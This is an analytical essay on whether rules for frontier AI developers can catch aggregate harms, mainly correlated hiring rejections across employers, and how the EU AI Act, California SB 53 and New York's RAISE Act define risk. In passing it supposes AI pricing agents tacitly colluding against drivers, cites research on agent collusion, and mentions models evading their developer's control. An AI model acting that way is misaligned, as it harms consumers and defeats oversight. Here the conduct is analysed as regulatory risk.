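# Can rules for frontier AI developers catch harms that arise only from many deployments together?

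## Who makes and uses AI models, and whom the frontier rules address

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that learns from very large collections of text, images or other data and can then do many different jobs, such as drafting a contract, writing code or sorting job applications. Chatbots like ChatGPT run on these models, and so does a growing amount of other software, whose users may never learn which model it uses. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment whose advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries. Few companies can afford that, but a great many use finished models, at very little cost by comparison.

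The result is a lopsided industry. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 model providers, collected more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and found links among about 9,700 organisations. That number includes investors, universities and regulators, and the search covered the neighbourhood of the big model companies best, so it is a poor guide to how many small users sit at the far end. It does bear out the general shape, with control over resources concentrated at the top and use and risk spreading at the bottom. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, counted 13 developers of general-purpose models among the top 100 companies and 96 firms that deploy AI. (A company can be both.)

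### One model, from developer to job applicant

The value chain is the series of firms between the training of a model and its final use. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides it into four roles. One of the article's examples, software that screens job applicants, is familiar enough to follow through the whole chain.

The developer trains the model and chooses its architecture, training data and built-in safeguards. It knows a good deal about how the model tends to fail, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers do not know how customers will use their models. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still change it later or cut off a customer. It gives up that control if it publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model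 after release, and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

The next actor is a downstream modifier, in this case perhaps a start-up that trains the general model further on old CVs and the hiring decisions that followed. This extra training, called fine-tuning, typically costs less than one per cent as much as the original training, according to figures collected in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). The start-up sees its own data and changes but only partly knows how the developer made the original model. It can also do damage unintentionally. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safety training. Firms like this are numerous. Microsoft's service for running and adapting OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000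 by the end of that year, though not every client will have modified a model.

The integrator builds the modified model into a product, here a recruitment package that reads and ranks applications. It decides what the product is for, what information goes in, and what the recruiter sees. It relies on documents from further up the chain to understand the underlying model, and Teichmann observes that everything then depends on how good and complete those documents are. There may be several firms at this stage. Cen and colleagues record that IBM rents models from OpenAI for its clients' applications, and that ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft.

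The employer that buys the package is the deployer. It decides which vacancies go through the software, whether a person reads the low-ranked applications, and how to handle complaints. It sees its own applicants and hires, but not whom other employers have turned down.

The last party in the chain is the applicant, who sees a rejection. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that people at this end of the chain often have little view of what happens upstream. Unlike a large corporate customer, an applicant also has no contract to bargain over. Other parties have a limited view too, because each party can usually see and control only the components it manages, according to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), and there may be no one who sees the whole chain.

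These roles can overlap, since one large company may train a model, build it into a product and use that product on its own staff. The legal terms add some confusion because, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, "provider" covers both the firm that develops a model and the firm that markets a finished AI system, and the integrator is called a "downstream provider". "Deployer" has its everyday meaning of an organisation that uses the system in its work.

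### Three laws for the top of the chain

The EU adopted its Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, in 2024. The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, pass information to the firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission, and assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or have the model withdrawn (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

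California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", those who train models using more than a set amount of computing power. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as archived by AGORA, requires every frontier developer to publish a basic report on each new model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally.

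New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one in March 2026, which copies much of California's SB 53 almost word for word. The amendments, described in Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), dropped a yearly independent audit and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and gave oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, with power to write further rules.

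In all three laws, the heaviest duties for general-purpose models fall on the developer. SB 53 places no duties on the recruitment-software company or the employer unless one of them trains a frontier model. The AI Act imposes obligations on firms that build or use "high-risk" systems, but a July 2026 amending regulation postponed them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Why lawmakers began with developers

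Frontier rules address a few large developers partly because a regulator can meet regularly with a dozen or so companies but not with tens of thousands. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) write in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that a small number of companies do most frontier training because it takes such resources, and that those companies have become the main point at which safety work happens. Williams and colleagues call upstream developers a sensible place to start because they are generally well resourced and able to take effective measures. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes specialists and computing time that a small software firm doesn't have. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that those companies' models might one day need a law of their own.

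Another reason to regulate the developer is that a fault in the base model can pass into every product built on it, and only the developer can correct the fault before those products exist. *Recital 101* of the AI Act gives a similar reason, that model providers have a particular responsibility because their models may form the basis for a range of downstream systems. Product law has also long put the main duties on the manufacturer because the manufacturer controls the design.

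Expert opinion leans the same way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 international experts, who were surveyed in repeated rounds. For most risks, they assigned primary responsibility to general-purpose developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, while they saw users, bystanders and nearly every sector as vulnerable. The study compares this to aviation and medicines, where engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for dangers that the public faces. Such a survey shows where informed people would put responsibility, but it cannot show that a duty placed there would work.

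The leverage argument also depends on the fault being in the model, where the developer can find it. This is often the case. If a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer can discover this before release and train the model to refuse. Most products built on it will then refuse too, though someone determined to modify the model can still undo the training. The premise is much less obviously true for harms that come from how thousands of firms use a model.

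### Harm that only shows in the aggregate

An aggregate harm appears only when someone looks at many deployments together, so no test of one model or report of one incident would show it. The idea has several names. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, itself a frontier developer, write of "diffusion effects", the combined effects of widespread deployment and of interactions between AI systems. They argue that nobody can predict these effects by studying the model alone. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for risks that result from widespread deployment across society. They warn that the AI Act uses the phrase differently, tying it to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

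Some aggregate harms are small harms that add up. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every answer is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the assistant keeps confirming the same account, and other views become harder to consider. The harm to one user is private, but a similar slight push on many millions of users might change how a society gets along. Li and colleagues offer the case as an illustration, not a finding, and they note that someone who grows more isolated while using an assistant may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Repeated use can also do people good.

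In other cases many systems fail in the same way. Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject one suitable applicant in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five reject about one suitable applicant in 100,000. If all five run the same model and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, the figure is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so checking the employers one at a time would not reveal the difference. This situation is usually called monoculture, though it doesn't strictly require a single model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes the failure of one model used everywhere from the failure of several different models together. An employer that picks a different supplier from its competitors may therefore share more of their mistakes than it expects.

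Interactions between AI systems can also cause harm, even when none of the systems has a fault that a test would detect. If every petrol station in a town leaves its prices to an AI agent, each agent may learn that a price cut brings an immediate cut from the station opposite, and so none of them cuts. Drivers then pay more, although nobody agreed to anything and each agent is acting sensibly for its owner. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list markets among the settings for collusion between AI agents. They also describe agents with a shared goal failing to coordinate, and conflicts between agents whose goals differ. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that some of these hazards are absent when an agent operates alone, and that tests of single agents cannot predict them. Google DeepMind's safety planning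 lists "structural risks", where interacting agents cause harm with no one system at fault, alongside misuse, mistakes and misalignment, according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025).

Real cases will mix these. A flaw shared by many trading agents could start a chain of sales, and the agents' reactions to one another could then make it worse.

Lawmakers mostly wrote the frontier rules with single incidents in mind. SB 53's opening findings name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a single incident. The Commission's list of large-scale harms for the AI Act starts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, but it also includes manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which could cover much more. An attack with a biological weapon has a date and victims, and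 it depends on a capability that a developer could have tested for before release. When five employers reject the applicant, the model may pass its tests, each employer's results look normal, and nobody has an incident to report. Li and colleagues think that safety work tends to underrate gradual harms because vivid events are easier to describe and to assign to a team. They do not claim that gradual harms are as severe as catastrophes or entirely separate from them, since slow effects can contribute to a later disaster.

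Can duties on a handful of developers catch harms that arise only from many deployments together, and if they miss some, who should have a duty to prevent those? For a particular harm, the first step is to establish whether it would show up in a single deployment. If it would, it is an ordinary product fault and needs no special treatment. The next step is to check whether the law's definition of risk covers the harm, whether the models involved are large enough to fall under the law, and who answers for a model after another firm has modified it or built it into a product. A duty is of little use if nobody can detect the harm, so the next thing to find out is who could, and after that whether injured people could sue. Other law may already cover part of the problem, through sector regulators or through platform rules that depend on the number of users. Firms will also adapt to whichever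 layer of the supply chain the law regulates, and the choice of who should carry the duty has to allow for that.

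## Establishing that a harm comes from many deployments together

A harm usually comes from many deployments together if it would disappear if only one firm used the system, and if a competent test of each model alone would not reveal it. The test has to be competent because inadequate testing could miss a fault in a single model and make the harm look like an aggregate one.

Neither question has a clear answer until someone has described the harm precisely. Suppose recruitment software wrongly rejects a suitable applicant. The rejection by one employer is an individual harm, because it would happen even if only that firm used the software, and a trial on past applications could show how often it happens. If every employer uses the software, the same error can also leave the applicant with no interview anywhere. That is an aggregate harm, because it would not happen if only one firm used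 the software and the others judged the application independently. Testing the model would give its error rate, but not the number of applicants whom every employer wrongly rejects.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) expresses this distinction as a ratio. It divides the share of people who fail with every decision-maker by the share expected if the failures were unrelated, which is the product of the separate failure rates. For the five employers described earlier, who each wrongly reject one suitable applicant in ten, identical mistakes give a ratio of 10,000. With a single decision-maker, the ratio is always 1, however bad the decisions are, because both shares equal that decision-maker's failure rate.

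The two questions can also get different answers. Suppose a test shows that a model marks down people with gaps in their careers. One employer that uses it costs them one opening, and if all employers use it they may have nowhere left to apply. The exclusion needs many deployments, but the fault behind it is visible in the model, so a developer who tests for it can correct it. In the opposite case, the software misreads the application form of one particular employer. No laboratory test would find that, but it is an ordinary fault and the employer can find it in use. (For a chatbot that one company supplies to millions of people, the first question should be about one user, not one firm.)

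### The systemic exclusion rate

The systemic exclusion rate is the share of applicants whom every firm in a market rejects. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, apply it to interviews. Each firm ranks the applicants and interviews the top share, p. An applicant whose percentile rank falls below 1 − p at every firm is excluded, and the rate is:

systemic exclusion rate = applicants below the cut-off at every firm ÷ all applicants

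If 20 firms each independently interview a random quarter of the same applicants, an applicant has a 75% chance of being turned down by any one firm and about a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of being turned down by all 20. If all 20 firms use the same ranking, they turn down the same three-quarters of applicants, so 75% get no interview anywhere.

Neither figure is a target. Firms that choose at random exclude hardly anyone, but they interview many unqualified people. Twenty firms that judged applicants for the same job perfectly would all interview the same quarter of them and so exclude the other 75%. A high rate therefore shows that firms agree, but other evidence is needed to show that they are making the same mistakes.

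### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim and colleagues looked for that evidence in the answers of more than 350 language models. Their three datasets covered 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, 71 models answering 14,042 questions, and 20 models rating 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. Because two good models will agree on many right answers, the researchers compared each pair only on the multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. In the 71-model set, the two wrong answers matched about 60% of the time, compared with one third if each model had picked a wrong option at random. In the 349-model set, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

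Two models can share wrong answers more often than chance would predict because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But knowing why two models share a mistake doesn't help an applicant. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. Even after accounting for these links, Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models made more similar errors. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has announced a connection between the models.

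The researchers then simulated a market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random and used it to choose a quarter of the applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if each firm had chosen independently at random. The rate was somewhat higher when the firms all used models from the same company, or all used the latest models. The researchers note that some of those 20% may have been unsuitable. All the firms also had the same job description, which left less room for their choices to differ than in a market where employers want different things. The newest models in the résumé test date from 2024. If better models do share more errors, today's will overlap further, but that is an extrapolation.

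In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked where the agreement comes from. They compared two versions each of ten open-weight models, which came from different providers and had 14 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The base version was trained only to predict text, and the post-trained version was trained further to follow instructions and act as an assistant.

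Each prompt gave the model a vacancy and two short applicant profiles, built from labour-market data on 76 occupations, and asked whom to interview. The researchers changed the name and graduation year on one profile to signal eight combinations of race, gender and age, and kept the job history, skills and degree the same. Any difference in how often a model chose the eight versions must therefore come from the name or graduation year. They ran every version 20 times, swapping the order of the two profiles halfway, for 121,600 decisions per model.

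Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival more than half the time. The exclusion rate was 5.6% among base models and 17.3% among post-trained models. It would be about 1.1% if each model independently had an even chance of favoring the rival. Most of the rise after post-training seems to come from models agreeing about qualifications. The share of variation in the models' choices explained by race, gender and age hardly changed, while the share explained by how well the profile matched the vacancy rose from 9.3% to 16.5%, which is an improvement for an employer.

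Exclusion rates differed across the eight demographic groups, ranging from 2.9% to 8.3% for base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% for post-trained models. Age accounted for most of the gap. Post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants on average and 14.5% of younger ones. Overall, post-training lowered the chance that a model would pick an older applicant by 3.6 percentage points, and the chance fell in eight of the ten models. The developer of one of them, Olmo, publishes versions from intermediate training stages, so the researchers could see when the change happened. Olmo's age penalty grew from about 5 points to about 10 during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. That stage also improved the model's judgement of qualifications more than any other.

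The two questions separate this result into two parts. An audit of any one post-trained model could find its age penalty, which ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 points across models, and an older applicant who loses a job at one employer because of that penalty has suffered ordinary age discrimination. The same audit could not measure the share of older applicants whom nearly every model rejects, because that share depends on how much the models' decisions overlap.

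### What simulated hiring cannot show

Nobody got or lost a job in either experiment. In the study by Bone and colleagues, an excluded applicant had lost to the same rival for the same vacancy before ten judges, which is narrower than being rejected by ten employers for ten vacancies. The level of exclusion also depends heavily on the set-up, so 17.3% can't be an estimate for any actual labour market. When the researchers asked the models to rate one applicant from 1 to 10, instead of choosing between two, exclusion across the groups ranged from 47% to 55% for post-trained models and stayed below 1% for base models. Post-training still raised exclusion, and older applicants still did worse.

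Real employers also write their own instructions, fine-tune models on their own records, and have recruiters who may overrule the ranking. Applicants choose where to apply and do not all apply for the same job. The experiments are good evidence that models from different companies share errors and biases, but they provide little evidence of how many people have gone without work as a result.

### Does losing interviews mean losing jobs?

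The theory began with a harm to employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate shared algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, each firm does better by adopting some such algorithms whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither adopted them.

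Sharing a ranking does harm at the second hire, because the firm that goes second takes the runner-up from a list whose errors have already affected the first choice. With its own ranking, that firm would get an independent assessment of the remaining candidates. One condition for this result is that whenever two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is better, on average, than the second choice on that list. The other is that a firm gains when its competitor chooses less accurately. A small improvement in accuracy does not make up for losing the independent assessment, though a large enough one does.

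This harm is almost purely aggregate. If only one firm uses the algorithm, that firm hires better people, and any test of the algorithm would correctly show that it beats the human evaluators. The loss may be small, however. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much a hiring market of this general type can lose when firms act selfishly, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such a market.

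Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2022 that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a base model, will tend to fail the same applicants. Their experiments supported this for training data, which reliably concentrated failures on the same people. Results for shared base models were mixed and depended on how each user adapted the model. Leaving the model fixed and training a simple classifier on top concentrated failures more than fine-tuning did. Sharing a base model therefore does not prove that products share mistakes, and a downstream modifier can reduce or increase the overlap.

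Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, object that this work leaves out the market. In their model, there are fewer jobs than applicants, and firms fill every job. If all firms prefer the same applicants, only one firm can hire each of them, and the other firms must hire people further down the list. The number of applicants left without a job is therefore the same whether or not firms share an algorithm.

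A shared algorithm changes which applicants find work. When many firms judge independently, a strong applicant has many chances to get a high score somewhere, and with enough firms the strongest applicants almost always find work. With a shared algorithm, each applicant has only one score, and an error in it can shut out a strong applicant while a weaker one gets in. But an applicant with a good score receives offers from every firm and can take the one they like best. Peng and Garg conclude that applicants are better off on average under monoculture, in the sense that they end up at firms they prefer, although some are less likely to find a job at all.

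Kim and colleagues tested these predictions with real résumés, in a simulated market of 60 applicants and 30 firms with one vacancy each. Successful applicants did get the best matches on average when all the firms used one model, but that average leaves out everyone who found no job, and the same arrangement had excluded the most people from interviews. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people who are able to apply everywhere. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

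In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the latter one of the two people who started the theory, take the objection further. They argue that an interview is worth little to someone who does not get the job, so the exclusion rate measures the wrong thing. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether or not the firms share a ranking. They are more equivocal about groups. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, sharing one algorithm guarantees that a whole group goes without work, while using a mixture gives that group's members some chance. If no algorithm is that extreme, a single one cannot shut out a whole group, but a mixture might do so by accident.

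Hedden and Raghavan do concede a different weakness of shared systems. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate, a shared platform may stop showing that person and never get evidence that it was wrong. In their simulations, independent systems found more of the good candidates over time than an ordinary shared one did. A shared system with all the independent systems' information found about as many, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could build one in practice.

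Much of the disagreement depends on whether the number of jobs is fixed. A fixed number may be a fair approximation for a whole economy over several years, but in one hiring round, firms competing for the same few people may fail to fill their posts. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) models firms that see identical scores and must decide whom to interview. It measures success by the total number of applicants who accept a job, which can vary. Peng and Garg also say that their results do not deal with racial or other biases that a common algorithm might spread. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) studies a related problem, in which firms' rankings agree more closely about one group than about another. Its results hold even with few decision-makers.

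The objection limits what an exclusion rate can prove. If 20% of applicants get no interview, unemployment will not necessarily rise by anything like 20%, or at all. But even if total unemployment stays the same, a strong applicant who would have found work if employers had judged separately is still worse off. That applicant's loss is an aggregate harm, and so is the loss to the employers who would have hired them.

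### Evidence from real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from an actual market. It uses the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played a set of online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to pick out people who played like the client's existing staff. The researchers count applicants the model did not recommend as rejected, because employers were unlikely to consider them further.

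Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, the models rejected 4%, or about 21 people, from all ten. That is more than independent decisions would produce, but the number of people is very small. The evidence is much stronger for people who made fewer applications. Of the roughly 35,700 people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have got none. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate, and found more people rejected every time than independent decisions would produce, however many applications they made.

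Part of the explanation is that the company kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for each new application, so one poor session could hurt a person's applications to several employers, even if those employers had different models. The researchers also found 42 models that served more than one employer. Testing any of these models alone would not have shown how many people all of them rejected.

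For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was almost exactly what independent decisions would give. This supports the idea that a common vendor makes a difference, but the comparison is not quite fair. Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, and careful employers with nothing in common would still turn down some of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' quality, so they can't say how much of the excess was error.

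They could, however, rerun the models, and they calculated whether 495 of them would have recommended each of 939 applicants. Even the least successful applicant would have been recommended by 52 models. The researchers then simulated each applicant applying to a random selection of positions that similar people had applied for. It took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. So in this market the overlap made the search longer but did not shut applicants out entirely.

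The study shows that correlated rejection happens outside simulations. However, it does not track final hiring decisions, and it covers only one vendor, whose games may not behave like software that reads résumés. Nobody has yet shown correlated rejection in a real market among employers that screen with general-purpose language models.

### Where this step goes wrong

The most common mistake is to treat a harm as aggregate because it is widespread. American regulators become concerned when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. In the pymetrics records, every racial group passed this test when all positions were pooled, but pooling hid a problem. When Bommasani and colleagues checked the positions one at a time, 10.6% of them fell short for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.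 Although tens of thousands of applications are involved, this is an individual harm repeated many times, because each employer could have found the problem in its own figures. Calling it aggregate would let each employer deny responsibility.

The opposite mistake is to find a fault in one model and stop there. The age penalty in the ten language models is an ordinary fault in each. Correcting it in one would help that model's users but would do little for older applicants if the other nine still had it. It is better to record two harms, the biased decision and the lack of any alternative, because the duties to prevent them may need to be assigned differently.

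Agreement can also be justified, as when every law firm rejects a person who has not passed the bar exam. Showing that an overlap is harmful therefore requires independent evidence of who was suitable, such as human ratings or later job performance. Kim and colleagues had people rate a quarter of their résumé pairings for this reason, though they admit that such ratings are subjective.

The last difficulty is choosing a baseline. The 0.3% figure is calculated as if employers chose independently, but human recruiters have never been fully independent. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive people and underrate those with foreign accents. Still, human bias varies between employers. In Kline and colleagues' research, 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant who met it at one company had a reasonable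 chance of escaping it at another. The overlap with the software should be compared with the overlap among the recruiters it replaced, but nobody has measured the recruiters' overlap for most employers.

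## Checking whether the law's definition of risk covers the harm

An investigator might show that several employers' software rejects the same suitable applicants, and that the overlap is greater than it was among human recruiters. That alone would not oblige a frontier developer to do anything, because the duties to assess and reduce risks apply only to risks that fit a legal definition. The defined term is "catastrophic risk" in California and New York, and "systemic risk" in the EU. Whether a harm fits usually depends on a few phrases in the definition.

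### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

Under SB 53, in the copy kept by AGORA, a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material. It is the risk that a frontier developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will play a material part in one of two harms. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following":

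- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this almost word for word.

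The hiring case is easiest when all the employers' products run on one frontier model. It then meets the opening words of the definition with little difficulty. Research on shared errors has been public for years, so a developer can foresee them, and a model that ranks applicants contributes materially to their rejection.

The Acts probably don't cover this kind of harm, though. A rejected applicant has not died or suffered a serious injury in any ordinary sense. Both Acts count intangible property, but a court would probably not treat the lost wages as property, because wages from a job the applicant never had are an expectation. The amount is less of an obstacle, since losses of $50,000 each would reach $1 billion with only about 20,000 excluded people.

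There is also no single incident. The employers make separate decisions over months, and neither Act defines "incident" in a way that would combine them. A lawyer could argue that the incident was the release of a faulty model, but the definition ties the incident to the model doing one of the listed things, and releasing a model is the developer's action.

Ranking CVs isn't on the list either, because discrimination is not among the four crimes and software that ranks applicants as the employer asked is not evading anyone's control. Any one of these failures would keep the harm outside the definition.

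The definition has no comma before "arising from a single incident", and American courts often apply a phrase like that only to the words just before it. On that reading, the single-incident condition would limit property damage but not deaths. The list of model conduct is part of the same phrase, however, so it too would limit only property damage, and every foreseeable risk of 51 deaths from a frontier model would count, whatever the model did. It is hard to believe that the legislature meant such a careful list to apply only to property.

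The definitions also leave out some financial harms, because neither Act counts a fall in the value of shares as property damage. If many trading agents sell at once and the stock market drops, shareholders could lose hundreds of billions of dollars, and none of that loss would count towards the threshold. Losses on bonds or currencies might still count. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the share-value exemption among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

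Some aggregate harms could still qualify if they happen suddenly. For example, thousands of unsupervised agents running on one frontier model, each harmless when tested alone, might react to one another and together disable a hospital network's computers. If more than 50 patients died, the event could count as a single incident, a cyberattack and an aggregate harm. The definition leaves out gradual or scattered harm, and harm from conduct that isn't on its list.

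New York's original law did not limit "critical harm" to a single incident. It defined the term as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. According to Cooley, the 2026 amendments lowered the number of people but required the harm to come from a single incident. A series of smaller thefts by AI agents might have been more likely to count under the original definition. The hiring case would not have been, because the original law also required particular kinds of conduct.

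Only the legislature could widen the definition of catastrophic risk in either state. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but its mandate doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new office has a broader mandate. From January 2028, its annual report must include any updates it recommends to the Act.

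There are sensible reasons to keep the definition narrow. A developer can test for the listed dangers, and a regulator can ask to see the results. SB 53's published safety plans, risk assessments and ban on misleading statements rely on the term "catastrophic risk". If that term included any serious effect on society, developers would have trouble knowing what to assess, and the state would have trouble proving that they had failed to assess it. Both Acts also leave duties under other laws in place, so a harm outside this definition may still be unlawful.

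### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), does not require a minimum number of deaths or that the harm come from a single incident. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, by Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, divides the definition into three elements. The risk must be significant, because of either the models' reach or effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. And it must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

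In the hiring case, an error in a widely used model can clearly spread down the value chain, through the recruitment package to employers and their applicants. Being shut out of work is serious, particularly if it happens more often to older people or an ethnic minority. The difficulty is the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues think could mean three things.

It could mean that the whole category of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. Older models can also help with cyberattacks, disinformation or bioterrorism, so this reading would exclude many risks the lawmakers plainly had in mind.

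It could instead refer to the level of risk. The Act defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. If that combination is significantly worse for the most advanced models, the risk is specific to them, even though weaker models pose some of it too. If the risk is about the same for both, it isn't systemic, however high it is.

On the loosest reading, the risk need only come from a capability that the most advanced models have, even one that other models share, such as writing text. This reading would cover large-scale discrimination and false statements by chatbots with little need for argument.

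Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the risk-level reading prevails. That reading fits the Act's definition of risk, and Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes systemic risks as increasing with model capabilities. The loosest reading fits badly with Article 51, which identifies high-impact capabilities through benchmarks and training compute. Those measures would be poorly suited to identifying a capability as ordinary as writing text. The Commission's guidelines also assume that high-impact capabilities are particular to the most advanced models.

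The argument is persuasive, but the question is not settled. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guidelines are not binding and acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

On the risk-level reading, the investigator needs to show that better models make the problem worse. Some evidence supports this. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, and in the experiment by Bone and colleagues, post-training roughly tripled the exclusion rate. But that experiment used modestly sized models, and companies well behind the frontier also post-train their models. A developer could reply that an employer using last year's cheaper model would exclude mostly the same people.

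This test is awkward to apply to false statements. Hacker and colleagues cite research in which GPT-3.5 produced them 40% of the time and the later GPT-4 29% of the time. If the risk falls as models improve, it is not specific to the best ones, though many people may still be relying on wrong answers. The remaining argument for covering false statements, which Hacker and colleagues call "a narrow road", is that a better model's mistakes are more convincing and so do more harm.

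They are more confident about discrimination, which they conclude counts as systemic risk when it happens on a large scale. They admit that research on model size and bias is mixed. Training can reduce overt prejudice in a model's output, but subtler prejudices seem to grow with size in some model families. Their conclusion therefore relies heavily on the most advanced models having more users, who trust them more. That reasonably explains why the harm is large, but it stretches the idea of a risk specific to capabilities, because a cheap, mediocre model can also have millions of users.

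The conclusion also covers only discrimination, which is one part of the hiring problem. A strong applicant whom every employer rejects because of the same arbitrary error may not belong to any protected group. The investigator would then have to rely on another fundamental right or on an effect on society as a whole.

### An effect on the EU market

Article 3(65) also requires a significant impact on the "Union market". Hacker and colleagues criticise this wording because AI may damage people's dignity, democratic debate or the environment, and affect trade only indirectly. They trace the wording to the Act's origins in product-safety law and to its legal basis, an EU power to harmonise the internal market. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the same legal basis but no such condition in its rules on systemic risk.

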